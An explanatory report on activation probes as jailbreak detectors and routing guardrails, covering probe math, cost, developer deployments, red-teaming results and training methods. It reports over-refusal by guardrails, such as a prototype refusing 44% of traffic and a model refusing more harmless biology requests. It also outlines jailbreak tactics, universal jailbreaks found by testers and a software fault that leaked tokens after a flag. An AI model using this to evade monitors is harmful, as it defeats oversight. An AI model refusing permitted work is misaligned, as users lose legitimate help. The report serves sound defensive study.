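# Activation probes as jailbreak detectors and routing guardrails in frontier AI systems

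## What is an activation probe, and why use one against jailbreaks?

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text to estimate whether the text has some property. Developers of large AI systems have begun to use probes against misuse, to detect harmful conversations such as those seeking help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. If the probe's estimate is high enough, the system can step in, for example by cutting off the answer.

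### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list, drawing on the tokens before it, so "bank" ends up with different numbers in a text about rivers than in a text about loans. After the last layer, the model uses the result to predict the next token, adds that token to the text and starts again. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass.

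The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with about 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each activation, according to *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026). The model therefore produces about 333,000 such numbers per token. Nobody assigns them meanings by hand; in training, the model learns to produce whatever numbers help it predict text. Simple methods can recover a good deal of information about the text from them.

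### Refusal training, jailbreaks and filters

The basic protection against misuse is refusal training, in which a developer trains a model to decline certain requests. Anthropic wrote in its announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that it trains its Claude models to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons, but that models remain vulnerable. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation built to extract help that the developer trained the model to refuse. Attackers use role-play, ciphers, riddles and slow escalation over many turns.

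The most worrying kind of jailbreak is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a trick that works once is of little use to a non-expert who wants to carry out a long technical process. Such a person needs many detailed answers, all of them correct, and cannot check them.

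Sharma and colleagues also measured how much refusal training helps against people trying to get round it, using a sample of prompts from a red-teaming programme that paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. An automated grader found that a model without any safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of these prompts, compared with about 14% for a model with refusal training. Filtering the prompts lowered the rate to 2%, and filtering both prompts and answers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is low because the attackers had often reworded their questions so heavily that even an unprotected model revealed little in response. They were also attacking a system that already had the filters, so the results apply to determined attackers and are weak evidence about casual misuse.

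The filters in that experiment are external classifiers, which are separate language models that read and classify the text of an exchange. An input classifier reads the prompt, while an output classifier reads the answer as it appears and can stop it partway. For an improved version of their system, Sharma and colleagues built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. Together, the classifiers blocked 95% of a large set of unfamiliar jailbreaks, while Sonnet alone blocked 14%.

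The filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. This is an increase over the model's refusal rate without the filters, although later work, including *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), quotes 0.38% as the refusal rate of the system.

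These figures come from a system that human attackers had not specifically targeted. The prototype that withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of red-teaming was far stricter and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, so the obvious way to improve an external filter is to use a larger classifier, which costs more to run. At the upper end, checking every interaction with a model about as capable as the one being guarded could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. Probes are attractive mainly as a way to avoid this trade-off between robustness and cost.

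### A linear probe worked by hand

The simplest probe is linear. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single constant. To compute w·x, we multiply each number in x by its weight and add the products. Adding b gives the logit, w·x + b. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit of 0 into 0.5, large positive logits into values near 1, and large negative logits into values near 0. Training a probe means searching for the w and b that give high scores to examples labelled harmful and low scores to examples labelled harmless, without changing the monitored model.

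Suppose that an activation had only three numbers, and that training had produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A request arrives with the activation x = (1.5, 0.5, 1.0). The products are 3.0, −0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 3.0. Adding b gives a logit of 2.0, and the sigmoid of 2.0 is about 0.88. The same arithmetic for eight invented requests, four of them harmful, gives these scores:

| Request | Label | Activation | Logit | Score |
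|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | (1.5, 0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| B | harmful | (1.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| C | harmful | (1.0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| D | harmful | (0.4, 0.3, 1.0) | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| E | harmless | (1.1, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| F | harmless | (0.5, 0.4, 0.4) | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| G | harmless | (0.2, 0.8, 0.4) | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| H | harmless | (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | −1.6 | 0.17 |

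The guardrail acts on a request when the probe's score is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the probe flags A, B, C and E. It misses one of the four harmful requests (a miss rate of 25%) and flags one of the four harmless ones (a false positive rate of 25%). At 0.75, it no longer flags E or C, so the false positive rate falls to zero but the miss rate rises to 50%. At 0.4, it catches every harmful request but also flags half of the harmless ones. No threshold separates the two groups completely, because E is harmless but scores higher than C and D, which are harmful. E might be a safety officer's question about storing a toxic chemical. Researchers call this a hard negative, meaning a harmless request that closely resembles a harmful one.

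On a real service, harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a 1% false positive rate is high, because it produces 10,000 flags for every million harmless requests. Researchers therefore usually fix a low false positive rate and measure how much harmful content a classifier catches at that rate. A working probe has thousands of weights and produces a score at every token. Its designers have to combine those scores into one verdict, which is harder while the model is still writing its answer.

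### Why a probe costs almost nothing to run

The monitored model must compute its activations to produce an answer. A probe reuses them, so the only extra computation is the weighted sum.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate the computation needed for a probe that takes in the activations of all layers at once. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation value. For a probe on Gemma 3 27B, they assume 46 layers with 4,096 values each, which gives 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. An external classifier has to run its own forward pass, which takes roughly two operations per parameter. Their example is the smaller Gemma 3 4B. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion parameters for it, excluding the part that handles images, so it needs about 8 billion operations per token. On these numbers, the external classifier does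 about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues assume dimensions that differ from those of the released 27B model. With the model's actual 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per activation, the probe needs about 667,000 operations and the ratio drops to about 12,000. This difference doesn't matter in practice. The estimate also understates the external classifier's compute because it leaves out the part of a forward pass that grows with the length of the conversation.

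Probes also save time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic post, that a probe on a model's output can produce its score while the model is generating, whereas a standalone classifier lags by at least one forward pass. However, a probe works only with the model whose activations its weights were fitted to, and only someone running that model can read those activations.

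The bolder claim that activations reveal things the text does not has weaker support so far than the argument from cost, which does not depend on it. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors given a model's original computations with monitors given only the same model's processing of an altered transcript. On tests of flattery and of instructions planted in a document, access to the original computations improved on the best alternative by at most 0.014, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

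### From diagnostic tool to misuse monitor

Probes were first used to study neural networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each of many layers in image-recognition networks. They compared the results to thermometer readings taken at many places at once, and stressed that the measurement must never influence the network. In ResNet-50, one of these networks, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed.

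A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself, but Alain and Bengio explain that the network puts that information into a more convenient form. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion, shown once as an image and once as a page of computer code. A person in the savannah could use only the image in time to react. The same reasoning explains why a weighted sum can be enough to detect a complicated property of a text, since the earlier layers have already done most of the computation needed.

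In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to language model safety. They distinguished reading a model's internal representations from controlling them, which means altering them to change what the model does. In an experiment directly relevant to jailbreaks, they took 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions and computed how the activations of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, differed between pairs of the two kinds. They then found the main direction of those differences and used it to classify new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy.

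When a jailbreak string of near-nonsense was attached to the instructions, Vicuna refused only 16% of the harmful ones, but the accuracy of classifying the instructions from its activations stayed above 90%. The model complied even though its activations still indicated that the request was harmful, and a probe can detect that kind of signal after refusal training has failed. However, these strings were designed only to defeat refusals, and an attacker who knows about a probe might try to fool it too.

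By 2025, researchers were comparing probes with the language models otherwise used as monitors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a single layer of the open model Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models on the same task and used roughly a millionth of the computation.

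Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained linear probes specifically to detect jailbreaks, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to learn how to build biological weapons. The probes performed as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model and added almost no computation. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the probes against people attacking them directly. Companies have since added such detectors to their defences. In Anthropic's second-generation system, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to compute. In its July 2026 account of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes "activation classifiers" that can stop an unsafe answer during generation.

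### Rules, detector and action

Discussions of guardrails often confuse the rules that define harm, the detector that applies them, and the action taken when it flags something, so people often criticize one when their objection is to another.

People choose the rules, which Sharma and colleagues wrote as a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is permitted, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is restricted, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of each category to train the classifiers. They note that the same labelled data can train a linear probe. A probe contains weights fitted to those labels rather than a list of rules, so a developer who wants to move the line between allowed and forbidden chemistry has to produce new examples and train it again. The choice of rules also affects the error rates. When Sharma and colleagues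 applied their improved method to a different constitution, from their red-teaming programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, they reported a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

The detector only produces a score. Kramár and colleagues' notation separates detection from the response to it. The probe and its threshold give a yes or a no, and after a yes the system can run whatever countermeasure the developer has chosen, such as halting the answer, running a larger classifier as a second check, or recording the case for later review. OpenAI also lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model.

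How accurate a detector must be depends on what happens when it flags a conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and their best language-model monitor caught 55%. They judged neither good enough to act alone where a false alarm directly affects the user. If a flag only triggers a further check, a much higher false positive rate is tolerable, and at rates of 20 to 40% their probes caught substantially more.

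The action can also fail when the detector works. During red-teaming of the first Constitutional Classifiers, one participant's report initially looked like a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which meant participants could still receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text.

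## Which AI developers run probes on live traffic, and what is the evidence?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each said that they run activation probes on requests from real users. OpenAI uses them to interrupt answers while a model is writing. Anthropic has described probes that monitor for cyber misuse without blocking anything, and has also tested a probe-based guardrail on live traffic without acting on its output. Google DeepMind has announced a deployment in its Gemini models but given few details.

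The best evidence that a developer uses probes on live traffic is its own statement that one runs on a released product. A shadow deployment is weaker evidence, because the guardrail processes live traffic and records its decisions but does not act on them. Some work, such as the study by McKenzie and colleagues, is research only. Other claims are inferences by journalists or commentators.

### Who can attach a probe?

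Almost all the evidence comes from developers because only someone who runs a model can read its activations. A company that builds a product on a closed model only sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back, so it has no activations to probe.

A probe trained on one model would not work on another, because its weights fit only the first model's activations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), activation patterns differ across models, so the company trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each one. A model's activations are lists of numbers, and the lists from two models may differ in length. Even if the lengths match, the 1,200th number in one list has no fixed relation to the 1,200th in the other, because each model developed its own way of representing information during training.

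A reseller could run every conversation through an open model on its own machines and attach a probe to that model. But it would then have to pay to run a second model on every conversation, which removes the probe's cost advantage.

Otherwise, the reseller depends on the developer's guardrail. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive person without penalising the whole account. A company that runs an open model on its own hardware has access to the activations and can add a probe, but anyone else who downloads the model can run it without one.

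### OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed account in its GPT-5.6 system card, a report on the models' abilities and safeguards released on 9 July 2026. OpenAI runs activation classifiers on Sol, the flagship model, and Terra, a cheaper one, but not on Luna, the fastest. It still treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical", the highest in its risk framework.

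One of the classifiers' two jobs is to interrupt answers. While the model writes, they monitor its activations for patterns that suggest it may be about to produce harmful content. If they detect such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, it resumes sending text. OpenAI reserves this arrangement for "higher risk use cases", a phrase it does not define.

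The other job is to sort conversations by topic. Fast classifiers check every conversation for content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. On Sol and Terra, some of these classifiers read activations. All three models also use an updated version of the topic classifiers from GPT-5.5 and earlier. If any classifier flags the content, the system passes it to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to apply OpenAI's rules. The reasoner identifies the response's threat category, if any, and blocks responses it classifies as high-risk.

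An activation classifier therefore never blocks a request on its own. If it flags a harmless question and the second check correctly clears it, the user sees a pause instead of a refusal.

OpenAI tested the monitoring system on deliberately hard and borderline examples drawn from real traffic, its investigators' cases and synthetic conversations. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. It may catch a larger share of ordinary harmful requests.

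These figures describe the whole system, from the topic classifiers to the safety reasoner. OpenAI does not report separate results for the activation classifiers, so outsiders can't tell how much harmful material they catch that the older safeguards would have missed. It also doesn't give a false positive rate alongside the figures. OpenAI claims Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That increase could reflect better detection, lower thresholds or both, and OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users.

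The company also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The final result shows that OpenAI had blocked this jailbreak, but it is weak evidence about attacks the company had not yet seen.

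OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) describes the same arrangement for Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 22 September, OpenAI added an appendix stating that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. Taken literally, this means that GPT-6 Sol has activation classifiers and GPT-6 Luna does not. Astra also has a new monitor for actions its user did not authorise, which reads the model's written reasoning and actions, not its activations.

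Much of Astra's extra protection comes from training. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it added activation classifiers with GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse, and that for Astra it invested further in the model's own refusals and in tracking misuse across conversations. On a set of cyber jailbreaks tested without the production safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If the complete system performs better for Astra than for Sol, the activation classifiers may therefore not be the reason.

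### Anthropic

Anthropic's second-generation guardrail against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse uses a linear probe as its first stage. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the system in a shadow deployment on production traffic, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. They call this a refusal rate in their abstract, but it is the share of traffic the system would have stopped, since a shadow deployment doesn't block anything. Some of those flags may have been correct.

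Anthropic clearly described live use of probes in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. In a post accompanying the release, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new cybersecurity probes that measure activations while Claude generates a response. The probes help Anthropic's Safeguards team find and respond to misuse. The company described blocking only as a possibility, writing that it "may institute real-time intervention".

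Fortune (2026) reported that the probes would flag potential misuse in real time, and that Anthropic was expanding its enforcement to include blocking malicious traffic. The article repeats the company's announcement, so it isn't independent evidence. A reader who saw only the article might also conclude that blocking had already begun.

Anthropic gave more detail in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for securing their software. There Anthropic wrote that its protection against cyber misuse relied on restricted access and on "probe classifiers" similar to those in its earlier guardrail research. The probes monitor three categories of use:

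- Prohibited use, such as developing computer worms, where the company expects harmless cases to be very rare.
- High-risk dual use, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), which has some harmless purposes but could cause significant harm.
- Dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which is often harmless.

Anthropic chose not to block any of these uses for Mythos Preview, because the partners were trusted defenders who needed the model for such work. For generally available models with strong cyber abilities, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual uses.

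Whether Anthropic used probes to carry out that plan is harder to establish. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Fable 5 for general use with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions sends users to the less capable Opus 4.8. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, calls the safeguards "classifiers", which could mean probes, external classifiers or a combination. Anthropic's earlier plans make probes a plausible component, but the term alone does not establish that Fable uses them.

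### Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, write that their findings "directly informed" the company's recent deployment of probes against cyberattacks in user-facing versions of Gemini. This is a first-hand statement of live use.

The experiments in the paper used Gemini 2.5 Flash and examined only users' prompts, not the model's answers. The announcement does not name the versions of Gemini that have probes or explain what happens after a flag. The company says the research "informed" the deployment, but it is unclear how closely the production probes resemble those in the paper. Although the company calls the deployment successful, the error rates from its experiments may not hold for live traffic.

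Kramár and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because it produces many hard negatives, which are harmless requests that look harmful. Requests from people defending their systems resemble those from attackers, as do ordinary programming questions to a lesser extent. All three developers have now reported running probes on live traffic in this area. The table summarises the evidence for each system.

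| Developer | System | Evidence | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Live use stated by the developer | Pause and second check, then block or resume |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | Live use implied by a reference to GPT-5.6 Sol | As for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic | Second-generation guardrail | Shadow deployment | Recorded only |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Live use stated by the developer | Safeguards team can respond; blocking only a possibility at launch |
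| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Live use stated by the developer, for selected partners | Monitoring without blocking |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Use of probes inferred from earlier plans | Block, or answer from a less capable model |
| Google DeepMind | Some versions of Gemini | Live use stated by the developer | Not specified in the announcement |

This report did not check for probes at Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral or the Chinese developers, or on the Claude Opus models released after 4.6, so their absence from the table does not mean that they have none.

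### Tests by outside organisations

Outside testers have examined safeguards that include probes, but the published results cover whole systems rather than the probes alone. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organisations attacked its safeguards for more than a month. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran several rounds of its own tests. OpenAI let these testers read the safety reasoner's written reasoning and see immediately how classifiers had labelled their attempts, which real attackers cannot do.

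OpenAI reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model do long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with little apparent loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

This is important evidence against treating the system as secure, although the testers' extra access made their work easier. It does not show which part failed. An attack might produce no signal that the activation classifiers can detect, which would call for a better probe, or it might trigger them and then get past the second check, which would call for a better reasoner.

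The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra on BioTIER, which contains both requests that a safeguarded model should refuse and harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. This means it refused almost five times as many harmless requests. BioTIER also counts answers with no substance as refusals, so it measures the model's training together with its guardrails.

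Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. However, the red-teaming section of the Astra card contains no jailbreak test by UK AISI, whose repeated jailbreaks had exposed the weaknesses in GPT-5.6, so the two models' results cannot be compared directly.

Anthropic's second-generation guardrail went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the results themselves, so this evidence is less independent than a test designed and published by an outside organization.

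### What the companies have not disclosed

OpenAI says its published account summarizes an internal report with more detail, some of which could help attackers. The public version does not identify the layers that OpenAI's activation classifiers read or the thresholds at which they act. Anthropic's announcements of the probes for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also omit this information. Kramár and colleagues took activations from "the middle of the model" in their experiments, but their description of the method does not give a layer number.

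OpenAI fits new classifiers to each model and has a team that responds quickly to newly reported jailbreaks. It has not published a schedule for updating the classifiers between releases, or said how often a fix involves retraining them rather than changing the safety reasoner or its rules. The frequency of retraining matters because a probe fitted to current attacks may miss those that appear a month later.

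OpenAI also has not published how often its activation classifiers flag live traffic in each domain. Anthropic's 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment and is an average over all the traffic it tested. Such an average can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is a virologist, that all users send the same number of requests, and that the guardrail blocks 20% of virologists' requests. Those blocks would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

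Developers have good reason to keep thresholds secret, because an attacker could use them to judge how far to disguise a request. Withholding flag rates by domain is harder to justify. Knowing that a guardrail stops, say, 2% of cybersecurity conversations would help an attacker little, but security researchers and biologists could use such figures to judge how often the system interrupts legitimate work. They would also need to know how many of the flags were correct, which requires people to review a sample of the flagged conversations.

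## How is a probe trained to spot harm while an answer is being written?

Anthropic has described in detail how it trains a probe to monitor an answer as the model writes it. The main difficulty is that the probe must score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange (the user's prompt and the model's response). A "harmful" label indicates that something harmful appears in the exchange, but not where.

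A harmful exchange usually starts harmlessly. Someone might ask about the history of nerve agents, receive several paragraphs of encyclopaedia material, and then steer the model towards how to produce them. A probe trained to treat every token of that exchange as harmful would learn to flag the history too. Scoring the exchange only at the end would give the correct classification, but too late to stop the user from reading the answer.

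Labels for individual tokens would help, but they are hard to produce. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes two automatic methods. One marks a token as harmful if a safety-trained model and an uncensored model give it very different probabilities. The other has GPT-4o-mini delete words from a harmful response until it becomes harmless, and marks the deleted words. After checking the results by hand, the researchers considered neither reliable and chose a rule based on parts of speech, which did better than both. It is also unclear what a correct token label would be, since many dangerous instructions consist of words that are harmless on their own.

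Cunningham, Wei and colleagues kept the exchange labels and changed how the probe learns from them.

### The training method

At each token position t, the probe joins the activations of every layer into one long list, x(t), and computes its logit as before, z(t) = w·x(t) + b.

During training, the researchers average each logit with the 15 before it:

a(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Because the logits are averaged over a 16-token window, a single odd word has little influence. If fifteen tokens have a logit of −1, the sixteenth needs a logit above 15 to make the average positive. Training skips the first 15 positions of an exchange because they don't have a full window. An exchange shorter than 16 tokens gets one average and one prediction.

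The other change is to the loss, the number that training minimizes. For yes-or-no labels, this is usually cross-entropy. If p is the probe's score at some position, the loss there is −log p in a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) in a harmless one, so it is small when the score matches the label.

Suppose two training exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later turns harmful. Activations depend only on the text so far, so they are identical throughout the shared paragraph, and the probe must give both exchanges the same score p. Their combined loss at each position is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. A score of 0.1 would describe the paragraph better but raise the combined loss from 1.39 to 2.41. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore pushes the scores of shared harmless openings towards 0.5.

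As a forecast of whether the exchange will turn harmful, 0.5 is correct here, because one of the two does. But the guardrail needs to know whether harm has already appeared. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore give each position a weight that depends on its averaged logit:

weight(t) = exp(a(t)/τ) / [sum of exp(a(s)/τ) over all positions s]

loss = sum over all positions of weight(t) × cross-entropy(t)

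This way of computing weights is called a softmax. The weights add up to 1 and grow exponentially with the averaged logit, so the positions that the probe scores as most harmful count most in the loss. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much more they count. With a τ near zero, only the highest-scoring position matters, while a very large τ makes all positions count equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

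Take an invented exchange with four averaged logits: −4, −4, −4 and 3. The table gives its loss under each possible label.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the three low scores are still right for its harmless opening. Equal weighting penalises them heavily, but softmax weighting gives them less than 0.3% of the total weight, which almost removes the penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and softmax weighting penalises it about four times as much as equal weighting does. This suits a live guardrail, where one flag can stop the rest of an answer.

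The weights have to depend on both the sign and the size of the logit. If they depended on size alone, training would heavily penalize the probe for a confident "harmless" prediction before the harm appeared, even though it was correct.

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles the same labels by building the expected order of events into training. The detector learns to score the first ten tokens of every response as harmless and the last ten according to the exchange's label. In between, training penalizes scores that jump around or fall. The detector has a small memory that it updates at every token, so it can keep a high score through a harmless closing remark. It has 20 million weights and adds less than half a millisecond per token. Li and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, report an average improvement of 15.61% over earlier detectors on F1, a measure that combines missed harm and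 false alarms. Their comparison predates the Anthropic method, so it doesn't show which of the two works better.

### Smoothing the scores in live use

When the probe is running on a live answer, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replace the 16-token average with an exponential moving average:

m(t) = γ × z(t) + (1 − γ) × m(t−1)

The smoothing factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest logit counts in the moving average. For each conversation, the system has to store only one number for the moving average, compared with the last 16 logits for a 16-token window. The researchers did not try the moving average in training, because the window already worked well there.

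The table uses two invented texts, with γ = 0.5, a starting value of 0 and a threshold of 2. The first is a harmless passage containing one alarming word. The second turns harmful and stays harmful.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text, raw logit | −3 | −3 | 5 | −3 |
| First text, smoothed | −1.5 | −2.25 | 1.38 | −0.81 |
| Second text, raw logit | −3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Second text, smoothed | −1.5 | 0.25 | 1.63 | 2.31 |

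At the third token of the first text, the smoothed value is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−2.25), or about 1.38, which is below the threshold of 2. The second text never reaches a raw logit of 5, but its smoothed value passes the threshold at the fourth token. Without smoothing, the probe would have flagged both texts at the third token. Smoothing removes the false alarm on the first text and delays the correct flag on the second by one token. It doesn't prevent every false alarm, because a raw logit above 6.25 at the third token of the first text would still have pushed the smoothed value over the threshold.

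A smaller γ gives earlier tokens more weight in the average. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection on Llama-3.1-8B got steadily worse as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With γ = 0.1, however, the second text would have to continue at a logit of 3 for nine more tokens before the smoothed value passed 2. The study measured whether a probe caught an exchange at all, so its results don't penalize late flags.

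### How well the method worked

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. A classifier built from the same model labeled each exchange with a probability of harm, although yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of their training data did not improve the probe.

They also found it faster to recompute the activations during training than to save them, because activations take up so much space. For example, the activations from all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B for a single 3,000-token conversation would take up about 2 GB at two bytes per number.

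The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get harmful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. It excluded red-teamers whose attempts had appeared in the training data. Each classifier's threshold was set so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged the complete answer harmful and the classifier never flagged the exchange.

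About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. That was a lower rate than for the smaller of two external classifiers and only slightly higher than for the larger one, which the researchers built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

The 1.4% is the share of attacks that produced a harmful answer without being flagged. It differs from the probe's miss rate because an attack that produced no harmful answer counts as a failure even if the probe missed it. The researchers say the true success rate may be higher, because they counted a flag at any point as a successful defence, even if the user could already have read something harmful by then. The attacks were also recorded, so nobody was adapting them to the probe, whereas people later did so when red-teaming the full system.

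The researchers then changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. A probe trained with neither averaging nor softmax weighting let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Probes that read only some of the layers did consistently worse than the probe that read all of them. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much longer windows did worse, presumably because they dilute short harmful passages.

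They also tried a loss that treats the highest score so far as the prediction at each position. This is closer to live use, since text that follows a flag never reaches the user. But only the highest-scoring position then affects the probe's weights, which can make training difficult. To avoid this, another variant starts with the ordinary scores and gradually moves to the running maximum. Softmax weighting with averaging beat both. Because the researchers compared these options on the same attacks that gave the 1.4% figure, that figure may make their chosen settings look slightly better than they are.

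The probe's one clear disadvantage was that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, though the researchers do not report the size of the difference. Using WildChat to set the threshold does little to prevent this, because most of the ChatGPT conversations in it are not about pathogens or toxic chemicals.

### Probes that judge a complete text

A probe has an easier task when it can wait until the end of a text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied this case in 2025, using only users' prompts and only questions about biological weapons. They chose prompts because the guarded model and the classifier both read the same prompt text, so they can share computation, and because prompts make up most of the tokens a service processes.

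Three kinds of probe were tested on a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the result. The moving-average probe is trained the same way, but when it runs, it scores every token, smooths the scores with a factor of 0.5 and takes the highest smoothed value. The suffix probe appends a question to the prompt, asking whether the conversation contains information that enables biological harm, and reads the activation at the end of that question.

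They also tried something between a probe and a separate classifier. They retrained a copy of the model's final layer to complete the appended question with "harmful" or "not". The copy takes the same input as the original layer, which is still used to write the answers. For comparison, they trained standalone classifiers of several sizes from the same model family.

The harmful half of the test had about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, disguised with techniques such as ciphers and jailbreak templates, and 2,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers during earlier red-teaming. Some of the disguises did not appear in the training data. The harmless examples included many borderline questions chosen because they looked harmful.

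| Detector | Added computation, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below a classifier that costs 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | Slightly above a classifier that costs 25% |

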